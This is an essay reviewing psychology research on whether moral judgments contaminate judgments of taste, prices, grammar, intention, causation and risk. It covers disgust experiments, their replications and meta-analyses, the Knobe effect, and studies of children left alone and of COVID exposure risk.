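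According to CHIBE's *‘Mental money laundering’ lifts constraints on Spending Morally Questionable Income*, many experiments have found that people are more generous with money they earned unethically. Imas, Loewenstein and Morewedge found that this generosity can disappear if people can obscure the money's source. People could behave this way without misjudging what the money can buy.

### What the thing would fetch

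In *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions* (2014), Newman and Bloom analysed prices paid at estate auctions of items that had belonged to John F. Kennedy and Jacqueline Onassis, Marilyn Monroe, and the fraudster Bernard Madoff and his wife Ruth. Kennedy's items sold for more the more physical contact people expected him to have had with them, while Bernard Madoff's sold for less.

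Newman and Bloom could not control how much contact owners had with their possessions, and a pair of worn shoes differs from a lamp in other ways. Used clothing might lose more value than used furniture no matter who owned it. Ruth Madoff's possessions are a partial check on this, because physical contact made no difference to their prices. Domain-b's *Celebrity touch raises auction prices* (2014) notes that people saw her as neither good nor bad.

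Newman and Bloom also asked 435 volunteers how much they would bid for a celebrity's sweater (*Researchers find people pay more at auctions if they believe a celebrity touched items*, 2014). Sterilising the sweater raised bids from those who disliked the celebrity (Bownds, *Magical thinking in auction biding*, 2014). Cleaning should not change how much people disapprove of the owner, so the increase suggests that the owner's contact with the sweater had lowered their bids. Hygiene could also explain the increase, since anyone's old sweater is more appealing once it is clean. But in the 2011 experiments by Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom, sterilising an object that a well-liked celebrity had touched made people less willing to pay a high price for it, which hygiene cannot explain.

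These bids measure what people will pay, which also affects market value. If buyers avoid things that Madoff wore, a dealer who expects Madoff's sweater to sell for a low price is correct, even if the dealer doesn't share the buyers' feelings. A low estimate for a used object with a known bad owner is therefore not enough to show moral contamination.

*Moral contagion* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2019) is the study that comes closest to asking about market price. Participants in a brain scanner saw second-hand goods, each with information about the previous owner's morals and a starting price set by computer. They adjusted the price to the one they thought most reasonable, setting lower prices when the owner was immoral and, to a smaller extent, higher prices when the owner was moral. Asking about a price rather than a wish to own the object is an improvement on most of the research. But a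 "reasonable" price might mean what the object would sell for, what a decent seller should ask, or what the participant would be happy to pay.

The brain scans do not settle which of the three readings people had in mind. The lower prices were associated with activity in the striatum when an immoral owner's object had a high starting price. This suggests that people reacted to the price as too high, which they would do on any of the three readings. Activity in regions that handle value also does not show that the brain treats moral and financial worth as the same thing. *Neuro-computational foundations of moral preferences* compared how people value human lives and money, and found at least partly different patterns of brain activity, with moral values in the right temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain, and financial values in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind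 the forehead.

Stellar and Willer's raffle study included a better measure. After filling out their tickets, participants estimated how many of eight food and drink items, such as a gallon of milk, a bottle of Pepsi and a Snickers bar, they could buy with the $50. The Walmart group consistently thought the money would buy fewer. The Stanford Daily's *Study shows morality affects perception of money* reports that participants were told to imagine spending the raffle money itself, and quotes Stellar, who was surprised that moral associations can affect "how much you think your money can buy you".

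This is strictly a judgment of market value, because groceries have shelf prices and a lawsuit over labour standards does not change how much milk fifty dollars will buy. If anything, people who pictured themselves shopping at Walmart, a chain known for low prices, should have expected the money to buy more. Of the experiments on tainted money and objects covered here, this one is the strongest candidate for moral contamination of a price judgment.

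However, this is a single result from 59 people. With about thirty people in each group, an experiment will miss an effect of half a standard deviation about as often as it finds one. The estimates also came after the tickets. Someone who has just passed up many chances to win $50 has a motive to decide that $50 is not much, and people who disapproved of Walmart may have expressed their disapproval in whatever answer they gave next. It is also unclear whether the Walmart group undervalued the money or the Target group overvalued it, which could only be determined by comparing their estimates with shelf prices.

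## Is disgust the cause?

Disgust is one proposed explanation for these effects on taste and price. If a story about bribery sets off the same response as rotten meat, the feeling could make the next drink taste worse or a murderer's sweater repellent. If the response is shared, a foul smell should also make wrongdoing seem worse. Most experiments have tested this reverse effect, using incidental disgust, which comes from a source unrelated to what the person is judging.

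In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) describe two theories of how people came to feel disgust at both filth and wrongdoing. The first is that disgust began as the reflex that makes newborns gape and push bitter substances out of their mouths, since bitterness often signals poison, and that people later came to reject filth, insects and immoral people in the same way. The second is that disgust evolved to keep people away from disease and spread to acts that bring disease to mind. In one version of this second theory, disgust also came to help groups coordinate to punish people who broke their norms.

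Disgust can explain the taste and price findings only if wrongdoing causes disgust and that disgust carries over to an unrelated drink or object. Experiments with smells and bitter drinks bear on the carry-over, because they test whether disgust at one thing affects the judgment of another. Disgust suits these experiments better than anger does, because a bad smell can disgust people without any moral judgment, whereas people usually get angry because they think someone has done wrong.

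### Does wrongdoing disgust people?

People often say that disgust is the cause. In one experiment that Landy and Goodwin describe, people who had read about a wrong were more likely to complete REVOL_ING as "revolting" than as "revolving". They were also more likely to choose a cleaning product as a gift to take home. Eskine and colleagues cite a similar finding, in which people who had lied by voicemail preferred mouthwash to other products and people who had lied by email preferred hand sanitiser.

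But in everyday English "disgusted" can also mean angry. The grimace people make at an unfair offer of money resembles the one they make at filth, but it may be a deliberate signal of disapproval.

*On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality* (2015) reports two small studies that separated these possibilities. In the first, anger was more strongly associated with judgments of immorality than any other negative emotion, and disgust had only a modest association after controlling for anger. The second study separated immorality from signs of infection. In one scenario, a nurse changed an elderly patient's soiled sheets, which is disgusting but good. The link between disgust and immorality largely disappeared. The two ratings correlated significantly for only 5.5 per cent of participants, close to the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance. The studies used a small set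 of written scenarios, so people might react differently to wrongs they see for themselves.

### Hypnosis, smells, desks and drinks

Wheatley and Haidt published the earliest experiment on incidental disgust and moral judgment in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel a brief pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read stories about various wrongs, and half of the stories contained the word. They judged the same behaviour more harshly when the story contained the word.

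Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Jordan (2008) used more everyday sources of disgust. They released fart spray near some participants and sat others at a filthy desk. In further experiments, people wrote about a disgusting experience or watched a scene from the film *Trainspotting* in which a drug addict searches a filthy toilet for his drugs. Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011) gave people either Swedish Bitters (a bitter herbal digestive), fruit punch or water, then asked how wrong various acts were, such as a man eating his dead dog, another man taking library books without checking them out, and a politician condemning corruption while accepting bribes.

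Landy and Goodwin calculated an effect size for each experiment, where a positive number means that disgust made moral judgments harsher.

| Source of disgust | People | d |
|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | 63 | 0.25 |
| Foul smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Filthy desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Writing about a disgusting experience | 69 | 0.04 |
| Film of a filthy toilet | 133 | 0.27 |
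| Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

The effects of the desk, the writing and the film are small because they appeared only in people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations. Schnall and her co-authors also ran a pilot study in which plunging an arm into something gooey had no effect on people's moral judgments. They attributed this to the goo being too obvious a source of disgust. On their theory, people mistake a feeling caused by the smell or the desk for a reaction to the story, and they cannot make this mistake if they know exactly why they feel sick.

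This may be right, but Landy and Goodwin point out that it could explain away almost any failed experiment. Unless researchers can say in advance how much disgust is too much, no result would count against the theory. The theory also fits poorly with the result for the bitter drink, Swedish Bitters, which had by far the largest effect in the table even though people who drank it would have known where the bad taste came from.

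### What fifty studies show together

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 studies of incidental disgust and moral judgment, 19 of them unpublished. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which accounts for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's moral judgments. The vast majority of the studies confirmed that their smells, films or drinks had disgusted people, so weak disgust does not explain the small effect.

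The published studies had an average effect of 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03. This suggests publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Small studies vary a lot by chance, so their results should fall about evenly above and below the average. Most of the small published studies fell above it, so some below it seemed to be missing. Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction that fills in the missing studies with mirror images of those above the average. It added ten studies, and the estimate for the published research fell to -0.01, with a plausible range from -0.12 to 0.10.

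The corrected figure depends on guesswork about unseen studies. Small studies can also produce larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as a stronger smell or closer supervision, and Landy and Goodwin chose a version of the correction that tends to add more studies. But the unpublished studies they obtained support the same conclusion without any correction.

Even 0.11 may be too high, because many of the experiments gave people something to disapprove of as well as something disgusting. Participants may have disapproved of the addict in the film, or of an experimenter who made them work at a greasy desk. Someone annoyed at one person's behaviour may judge the next person more harshly. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small,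 but the largest of the 50 experiments had 375 people in total.

Disgusting tastes and smells had a larger average effect, 0.37, but that figure came from only eight estimates, which included the bitter drink experiment and were not all from separate studies. Landy and Goodwin had predicted that disgust would most affect judgments of acts that violate bodily or sexual purity, but the effect was 0.10 for these acts and 0.11 for other wrongs.

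In *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied that the meta-analysis supported them and that Landy and Goodwin had drawn the wrong conclusions from it. Landy and Goodwin defended their conclusions in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate* (2015). Schnall and colleagues also argued that disgusting tastes have an especially strong effect on moral judgment, and that disgust affects people more when they don't connect its source with the judgment. Both ideas can be tested, and the bitter drink was the obvious place to start.

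### The bitter drink again

In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues report eleven repeats of the experiment at universities in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 people in total. Each lab registered its plan before collecting data. The researchers told participants that the study was about arm movements and had them down a drink in one go before each half of the stories.

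The bitter drink disgusted people, who rated it 5.84 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 1.36 for water. But it had little effect on their moral judgments. On a 100-point scale of wrongness, the average was 70.65 after the bitter drink, 68.94 after water and 71.29 after fruit punch. The effect was 0.10 compared with water and -0.05 compared with punch, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The original experiment had found effects of more than 1 for both comparisons.

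A more sensitive analysis of the same data did find judgments about three points harsher after the bitter drink than after water. But people who drank punch were at least as harsh as those who drank bitters, and in the largest lab, with 439 people, the punch drinkers were the harshest. Disgust can't explain that, since people did not find the punch disgusting. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that any real effect may come from drinking something with a flavour.

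Ghelfi and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 3 means the results are three times as likely if the drink has an effect as if it has none, and a factor of one third means the opposite. They treated anything in between as inconclusive. In the simplest test, which ignored the original experiment, results from seven of the eleven labs favoured no effect of bitters compared with water, and results from eight favoured no effect compared with punch. No lab's results favoured an effect in either comparison. A second test compared how well the new data fitted the original effect and no effect. For bitters compared with water, results from two labs, with only 59 and 24 participants, favoured the original effect, and results from eight labs favoured no effect.

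One test gave the theory more support. When Ghelfi and colleagues pooled each lab's data with the original experiment's, the results for four labs favoured an effect in each comparison, mostly because the original effect was so large that it outweighed the smaller labs' data.

The new data also provide a test of the idea that disgust works best on people who do not suspect a connection. Among participants who had not guessed the hypothesis, those who drank bitters were about 4.5 points harsher than those who drank water, as the idea predicts, but no harsher than those who drank punch. The original finding that conservatives were especially susceptible did not replicate either, although the new studies included only 162 conservatives, too few to conclude much about them.

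The six stories are a weakness in all of this evidence. People's ratings of the different acts were not closely correlated, so the average score is a noisy measure of how harsh someone is. Noise can hide a small effect, but it is unlikely to hide one as large as the original in a sample twenty times the size.

### Searching for the right people

The effect might still exist in some kinds of people. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, tested this in two samples totalling 1,412 people. They measured sensitivity to bodily states, the trait that had seemed to matter in the experiments with the desk and the film, and in the second sample they also measured how easily people could access their own moods. Disgust did not make moral judgments harsher overall, and neither factor changed this. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2021) repeated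 three experiments in which disgust had made people act less ethically, and found no effect in any of them among 1,239 participants.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had 36 Chinese undergraduates judge the same six wrongs three times, two weeks apart, with an open bottle of strawberry scent, fishy scent or plain water in front of them. Students judged acts of harm, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly with the fishy smell than with the strawberry one (d = 0.41). But the fishy smell made no clear difference compared with water (d = 0.12), which is the better test of whether disgust makes judgments harsher. The strawberry scent may have made people slightly more lenient. The smells had no reliable effect on judgments of acts such as drinking urine, where a link with disgust should be easiest to find.

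Li and colleagues also tested 93 children aged three to five. The fishy smell made the four-year-olds judge both kinds of wrong more harshly than plain water did, by nearly half a standard deviation. It had no detectable effect on the three- or five-year-olds. Li and colleagues suggest that the influence of smell narrows as children develop more control over their thinking. An effect found only in the four-year-olds could also be chance, especially with only 28 of them and so many comparisons.

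*People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* (2024) acknowledges doubts about whether incidental disgust has any replicable effect on moral judgment, and instead examines how people judge someone who is disgusting. This disgust is not incidental, because it is a response to the person being judged.

### Why a disgust-prone personality is different evidence

People who feel disgust more easily tend to make harsher moral judgments. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 estimates of this relationship from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of .23, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in moral judgment. *Age and moral disgust* (2025) found the same tendency, whatever the age of the person in the story.

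With so many people, there is little doubt that disgust sensitivity and strict moral judgment are correlated, but the correlation is not evidence of contamination. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict moral judgment could cause disgust sensitivity. Much of what disgusts people in daily life, such as dog mess on the pavement or a stranger's body odour, results from someone breaking a social norm, so a person who is quick to notice such violations will feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism could also produce the correlation, since it is associated with both disgust sensitivity and, at least in some conditions, a more punitive attitude to wrongdoing.

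The questionnaires may also partly measure the same thing. Donner and colleagues found a stronger association for sexual disgust than for disgust in general. Someone who disapproves of certain sexual acts can express this both by calling them disgusting and by calling them wrong.

If a disgust-prone temperament makes people stricter, it may do so slowly, by shaping their principles. A squeamish child, for example, might grow up to believe that the body is sacred and consistently condemn every violation of it, whether or not there is a bad smell in the room. Contamination would require the judgment to change with the irrelevant feeling, and the experiments that varied the feeling found little or no such effect.

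### Disgust and prices

The evidence that disgust affects prices comes from a different kind of experiment. In *Heart Strings and Purse Strings*, Lerner, Small and Loewenstein (2004) showed 199 people a film clip and then asked them to value a set of highlighter pens. One group saw the toilet scene from *Trainspotting*, another saw a sad scene in which a boy's mentor dies, and the third saw fish on a coral reef. The researchers told participants that the clip and the pricing task were separate studies run by different professors, and no participant guessed that one might affect the other.

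Half of the participants owned the pens and chose whether to keep or sell them at each of 28 prices from 50 cents to $14. The others did not own the pens and chose whether to receive the pens or the money at each of the same prices. One of each person's choices, picked at random, then took effect, so people had a reason to answer honestly. After the coral reef clip, owners valued the pens at $4.80 on average and non-owners at $3.70. This is the usual endowment effect, in which people demand more for a thing they own than they would give up to get it.

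Disgust lowered both the owners' and the non-owners' prices, and it lowered the owners' price so much that the difference disappeared. Lerner and colleagues had predicted this because they thought disgust makes people want to get rid of what they have and avoid taking in anything new. A generally bad mood would not explain the result, because sadness lowered the owners' price but raised the non-owners' price.

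The comparison between disgust and the coral reef involved only about 130 people. Lerner and colleagues mention a second study that replicated the results for selling prices, but they do not report its figures. Other researchers have since repeated the sadness result in a new setting, but that doesn't help establish the effect of disgust. The disgust experiment used real money and disguised its purpose well, but its result has so far received far less scrutiny than the bitter drink result.

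The choices measured how much people wanted the pens, not what they thought a shop would charge, so the effect isn't a mistake about market value either. If the result holds, an object's association with something filthy could lower its price. But the disgust came from a toilet, and it would take a separate experiment to show that a labour lawsuit or a stolen banknote causes the same feeling.

### Taste and money without disgust

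The results of the experiments on taste and tainted money could hold even if the strong disgust account is wrong. The experiments varied moral information and measured taste, desire or price directly, so their results do not depend on whether a foul smell makes bribery seem worse. Influence can also run in only one direction, so Eskine and colleagues could be right that stories of wrongdoing make a drink less pleasant even if bitterness does not affect moral judgment.

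That drink experiment loses some credibility, however, because a surprising result is easier to believe when a well-supported theory predicts it. Like the bitter drink experiment, it had about sixty participants and found an effect larger than 1. When many labs repeated the bitter drink experiment, the effect shrank to 0.10 or less. The meat experiments had more participants and found smaller effects, which are more believable.

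Disgust is a poor explanation for several of these findings. It cannot explain why stories of good deeds improved the taste of the drink. In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, low wages lowered people's ratings of chocolate, although low pay is not physically disgusting. Tal, Gvili and Amar attribute the lower taste ratings in their experiments to moral disgust, but anger at the company or reluctance to praise its food would explain them equally well. Expectations about quality, moral preferences and the belief that an object carries its owner's essence could all affect taste or price without disgust.

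Factory-farmed meat may be the exception. Crowded indoor pens suggest dirt and disease as well as cruelty, so a person who pictures them could lose some appetite for the ham without making any moral judgment. That would be ordinary disgust at how the animals lived, and a filthy farm run by well-meaning people should reduce appetite in the same way.

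## Does moral content change people's judgments of grammar and of fact?

Judgments of grammar give a clearer test of whether moral content causes mistakes, because anyone can count the errors in a sentence. By contrast, someone who enjoys ham less after reading about caged animals, or who won't wear a murderer's sweater, isn't necessarily wrong about anything.

Cho and colleagues wrote MoralGrammar68, a set of 68 sentences about 17 actions. Seven of the actions are good (such as donating a kidney), three are neutral (such as taking the elevator) and seven are bad (such as attacking a crowded venue). Each action appears in four versions, with no grammatical errors, one error, two or three errors, and four or more, so moral content and the number of errors vary independently.

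Two separate groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences online. One group rated the morality of the actions and the other rated the grammar, both from -10 to +10. Each person saw half of the sentences in random order. Cho and colleagues report 41 raters per sentence, although 67 people rating half the sentences each would give only about 34. They published the average ratings for six of the sentences.

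| Sentence | Grammar | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life. | 8.88 | 9.05 |
| I donating my kidney save a stranger's life. | −3.71 | 9.53 |
| I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes. | −7.00 | 8.66 |
| I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients. | 8.21 | −8.14 |
| I selling counterfeit cancer medications desperate patients. | −5.44 | −8.38 |
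| I sells fake cancers medications for desperate patients. | −7.45 | −9.20 |

The errors lowered both sentences' grammar ratings by about 16 points and changed their morality ratings by at most about one point. The correct sentence about fake medicine scored 0.67 points lower for grammar than the correct sentence about the kidney, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between the grammar and morality ratings was .05. After accounting for the number of errors, Cho and colleagues found no clear effect of morality on the grammar ratings.

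There could still be a small effect. With 68 sentences, a correlation of .05 is compatible with a true value between about -.19 and .29. The range should probably be wider, because the sentences describe only 17 actions and so aren't independent. Errors cause most of the spread in the grammar ratings, so a modest moral effect would barely change r. If the bad actions scored one point lower than the good ones on the 20-point scale, r would still be below .1.

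The error levels are also inexact. Cho and colleagues count "I donate my kidney to save a stranger's life" as having one error, but it is correct English, and so is "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients." Since these miscounts affect both good and bad actions, they should not create or hide much of a correlation.

The instructions matter more, because Cho and colleagues told the grammar raters to consider the number of errors, which gave them a rule to apply, and didn't ask them what they thought of the actions. The result shows that people can keep morals out of a grammar rating under these conditions, but they might not if asked only how good each sentence was.

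### Disapproval of how people talk

Other experiments in which people rate the grammar of immoral or offensive sentences are hard to find. The closest evidence is about disapproval of the language itself.

Linguists often ask people how acceptable a sentence is, and other reactions can influence that answer more easily than they can influence a count of errors. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, argue that acceptability and grammaticality are separate. A sentence can sound fine even though it breaks the rules, or follow the rules but be so hard to process that it sounds wrong.

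Social attitudes can also affect acceptability. In German, *tun* ("do") as an auxiliary verb is a "grammatical taboo", meaning that people use it but regard it as bad German. *Processing Prescriptively Incorrect Comparative Particles* describes a study by Vogel that asked whether sentences were attractive, whether they were correct by the official rules, and how likely people were to say them. Sentences with taboo forms generally scored between normal and ungrammatical ones. But when the question was about attractiveness, the two best-known taboos scored as badly as ungrammatical sentences. When the question was about what people say, even *tun* scored as grammatical.

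*What do we learn when we adapt to reading regional constructions?* warns that attitudes about proper grammar can similarly contaminate acceptability ratings of American dialects. To prevent this, the researchers asked participants to imagine someone saying each sentence. Participants then rated a regional construction with "needs" (as in "the car needs washed") above sentences that no dialect allows. They did not rate double modals, such as "might could", above those sentences, even with the same instruction.

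Thinking that someone speaks badly is different from thinking that they acted badly, so these studies don't test moral contamination. They do suggest that outside attitudes can influence ratings of language, and that the wording of the question affects how much.

### Did the chairman do it intentionally?

There is much better evidence that moral content affects judgments of what someone did or meant to do. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

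Eighty-two per cent of those who read about the harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he had helped it intentionally, even though he was equally indifferent in both stories. Researchers have since found this "Knobe effect" in several countries, in children and with many other stories.

Most of that research used convenience samples. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. They found that 90.5 per cent said the harm was intentional and 7.5 per cent said the help was, a larger gap than in nearly all earlier studies. The gap varied with gender, migration background and whether the person was a manager, but not with personality.

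The Knobe effect grew in a large replication, whereas the effect of the bitter drink on moral judgment nearly disappeared. The order of the questions may have contributed to the larger Knobe effect. The German participants rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved just before they answered the question about intention, so they were already thinking about the morality of the case.

Whether this is moral contamination depends on what "intentionally" means, and philosophers disagree about that. Alicke and Nadelhoffer think people want to blame the chairman and mistakenly exaggerate how intentional the harm was in order to justify the blame.

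Knobe thinks that moral considerations are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. In a later version of his account, written with Dean Pettit, people compare the chairman's attitude with the attitude he ought to have. He ought to be reluctant to harm the environment, so his indifference puts him closer to wanting the harm than he should be. He also ought to want to help the environment, so the same indifference puts him further from wanting the benefit than he should be. On this account, judging the two cases differently is not an error, just as it is not an error to call a man of average height tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player.

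Adams and Steadman offer a third kind of explanation, in which people have further beliefs about what the chairman is thinking. The two stories differ in a way that might support such beliefs. The chairman who hears about the harm has a reason to stop and goes ahead anyway, so he has accepted the harm, whereas the chairman who hears about the benefit has no such reason to stop. Someone could reasonably conclude that only the first chairman made a decision about the environment.

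The Knobe effect is therefore poor evidence of contamination, although it is among the most reliable findings in this area. A related result is harder to defend as correct use of a concept. Beebe and Buckwalter (2010) gave people the same stories and asked whether the chairman *knew* what the programme would do to the environment. People were more willing to say he knew it would harm the environment than to say he knew it would help. The vice-president had told him about both outcomes in the same words, and it is less clear why knowing something should depend on whether it is bad.

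### Causes

Blame can also affect judgments about what caused an accident. In an experiment mentioned in Bet On It's *Helicopter Parenting and Moral Causation*, a driver has an accident while speeding home. People said he caused it to a greater degree if he was hurrying to hide his cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents.

It can be reasonable to consider morals when judging causes. Any accident has many causes, including the wet road, the other car and the time of day, and people who ask for *the* cause often want to know who should answer for it. It makes sense for them to pick out whatever broke a rule. That justifies blaming the speeding, which happened in both stories, but it doesn't justify counting the cocaine, which had no part in the crash. People may have taken the question to be about responsibility in general, in which case they answered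 a different question from the one they were asked.

The same blog post quotes a finding on something closer to a plain question of fact, whether capital punishment deters crime. People were less likely to believe that it does after reading an argument that it is wrong whatever its consequences, even though such an argument gives no information about deterrence. Psychologists call this "moral coherence", the tendency to bring factual beliefs into line with moral ones.

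### How much danger is the child in?

A parent's motives don't change how likely a child left in a car is to come to harm, so estimates of risk leave less room for a dispute about concepts. In *No Child Left Alone*, Thomas, Stanford and Sarnecka (2016) tested whether people's estimates depend on those motives anyway.

UC Irvine's *Why are we so afraid to leave children alone?* (2016) describes the six studies, which had 1,328 participants from a website for paid online tasks. Participants read about children who were alone for less than an hour, such as a ten-month-old asleep for 15 minutes in a cool car in a gym's underground garage, or an eight-year-old reading for 45 minutes in a coffee shop a block from home. Only the reason for the mother's absence varied. In one version, a car had hit her and briefly knocked her unconscious. In the others, she had left on purpose to work, volunteer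 for a charity, relax or meet an illicit lover.

Participants then estimated the danger to the child on a scale from 1 to 10. The average estimate was 6.99, and the most common was 10. Participants rated the danger higher when the mother had left the child on purpose than when she had been in an accident, and highest when she was meeting a lover.

Thomas and colleagues tested whether participants were using the danger scale to register disapproval only because they had no other way to express it. They gave some participants a separate question about whether the mother had done something wrong, expecting this to weaken the effect. Instead, the mother's reasons influenced the danger ratings even more, which counts against that explanation. The result also suggests that asking a moral question can strengthen moral influence on the next answer, which is one reason to be cautious about Cho and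 colleagues' grammar raters, who were never asked a moral question.

A more serious objection is that the mother's reason for leaving could be evidence about the risk to the child. Someone who leaves a baby to meet a lover might seem careless in general, and a careless mother is less likely to have fastened the straps or locked the car. Thomas and colleagues reply that a child left on purpose should be safer than one left by accident, because the parent can prepare, for example by giving the child a phone. This reply is good but incomplete, because a participant could think that the mother in the accident is normally careful, while the others have just shown that they take risks.

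The results for fathers are harder to explain in this way. Participants treated an absence for work more like an accident when the parent was a father, but not when the parent was a mother. The researchers suggest that people see work as more of an obligation for men, but that is not a good reason to think a working father's child is physically safer.

### The same exposure to a virus

O'Connor, Relihan and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments Impact Perceived Risks From COVID-19 Exposure*, ran a similar preregistered test on 841 Americans during the pandemic's winter surge. In one story, a man called Joe gets stuck in an elevator for 25 minutes with five strangers. Depending on the version, he was on his way to help an elderly neighbour whose air conditioner had failed in dangerous heat, to send a work document, or to buy cocaine. Participants rated his risk of catching the virus "from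 just this exposure event" from 1 to 10.

Participants rated the risk only about 0.10 standard deviations higher when the reason was bad than when it was good. Other stories varied whether the person meant to be exposed. In one, Olivia spends two minutes in a small room with twelve friends, either because she chose to drop in on a party or because her roommate had organised one without telling her. Participants rated the deliberate exposure 0.15 standard deviations riskier. The importance of the person's errand made no clear difference once morality was taken into account.

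These effects are small, perhaps partly because ratings were already very high in the stories about moral reasons, which left little room for a bad reason to raise them. Participants had also heard a great deal about how the virus spreads, so they may have relied less on their feelings about the person.

O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge that participants could have made reasonable inferences, such as picturing a cocaine user in a different sort of building, with neighbours who are more likely to be infected. But they point out that such inferences are hard to distinguish from rationalisation, because a person whose moral judgment has already raised their estimate will probably look for facts to support it.

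Science News' *Moral judgments about an activity’s COVID-19 risk can lead people astray* describes a similar result from Timmons and colleagues, who asked 800 people to rate how reasonable and how risky it was for someone to break social distancing guidelines. Participants thought the same exposure was less risky if the person had a more serious reason for it, such as needing a doctor or being terribly lonely. Needing a doctor doesn't make someone more moral, so people's risk judgments may depend on whether they think an action is justified, with morality as one kind of justification.

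O'Connor and colleagues suspect that experts do the same. In July 2020 the Texas Medical Association published a chart that ranked going to the beach as riskier than sitting in a doctor's waiting room, although the evidence already showed that outdoor spaces were safer. This is only an anecdote, and nobody knows how the association chose its rankings.

### Switching between standards

If people can't help seeing an action morally, asking them for another kind of judgment should make little difference. In *The Importance of Moral Construal*, Van Bavel, Packer and colleagues (2012) asked 44 students to judge 104 actions, such as recycling, shoplifting and getting a flu shot. Each student rated half the actions as morally right or wrong and the other half as personally good or bad for them, switching ratings every 13 actions. The computer assigned the actions at random, so each action received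 both kinds of rating, but from different students.

After each rating, the students said how many other people should do the same thing, from nobody to everybody. They answered this question faster after a moral rating (1.25 seconds) than after a personal one (1.44 seconds). They also made the moral ratings faster (3.6 seconds versus 3.9), and those ratings were slightly more extreme. These differences persisted each time the students changed tasks. A second experiment with 66 students used the labels "very bad" and "very good" for both kinds of rating and produced similar results, so the words "right" and "wrong" did not cause the differences. In a third experiment, people switched between moral and non-moral ratings from one action to the next.

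People can therefore change the standard by which they judge an action, and do so within seconds. But the experiments don't show that the personal ratings were free of moral influence. The two kinds of rating had almost identical averages (4.07 and 4.04 out of 7), and the personal ratings strongly predicted students' views on how many people should do the action. Some overlap is expected because shoplifting, for example, is wrong and can also get a student arrested. But without an independent measure of what is good for each student, nobody can tell how much of the overlap is legitimate.

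### Why a clear standard might help

Grammar raters who count errors follow a procedure that gives the same answer whether a sentence is about abandoned children or clean water. The participants in the risk studies had no such procedure. They couldn't look up how often a sleeping baby comes to harm in a garage, and "seven out of ten" doesn't correspond to any particular frequency, so no fact could show them that they should have said four. Under those conditions, a feeling about the mother can easily determine the rating.

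The standard probably has to be usable as well as public. A tape measure would have given the supposedly high-status lecturer's height, but the students had to judge it by eye. Stellar and Willer's participants had to guess how much $50 buys without checking shelf prices. Practice may also matter. Teachers routinely correct the grammar of essays they disagree with, and most people have had essays marked this way, but few have had their estimates of danger corrected.

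This explanation rests on comparing experiments that differ in much more than how clear their standards are. A direct test would reuse Cho and colleagues' sentences, telling half of the raters to count errors and asking the other half how good each sentence is. If the immoral sentences lost points only in the second group, that would show that the instruction to count errors protects people's judgments. Several of the language models that Cho and colleagues tested received the same instruction to consider the number of errors and still gave immoral sentences lower marks, so it evidently isn't enough for every rater.

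## How can conflation be told apart from judgments that merely go together?

Conflation is only one possible explanation for a correlation between moral and non-moral ratings. Suppose an editor rates readers' letters for decency and for spelling, and the two sets of ratings correlate at .40. The editor may be conflating the two, so that a vile letter seems badly spelled. But abusive writers may really spell worse, or haste may have caused both faults. The editor may reasonably treat abuse as a sign of carelessness. After giving a letter a low mark for decency, the editor may carry that mark over to spelling. The question may have been unclear, if it asked only how "good" the writing was. Or the editor may have guessed what the researcher hoped to find and adjusted the ratings to fit.

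Only some of these explanations involve moral contamination, and conflation is only one of those. The figure of .40 fits all the explanations equally well, so researchers need study designs in which each would lead to a different result.

### True and illusory halo

Suppose that 50 of 100 letters are abusive, and that 35 of the abusive letters and 15 of the polite ones contain misspellings. If an editor correctly identifies every letter that contains misspellings, the editor's marks will still correlate with abuse at (35 × 35 − 15 × 15) / 2,500 = .40. In an orthogonal set, with 25 letters for each combination of abusive or polite and misspelled or correctly spelled, the same editor's marks would not correlate with abuse.

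Researchers who study job ratings can't build such a set, because they have to study workers as they are. They instead distinguish true halo from illusory halo, as Cooper did in an often-cited 1981 review. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, attribute true halo to similar criteria and illusory halo to the rater's bias. For example, a salesman who knows the products well probably does serve customers better, so high marks for both could be true halo. If his manager also marks him as punctual without checking the time sheets, the mark for punctuality reflects illusory halo.

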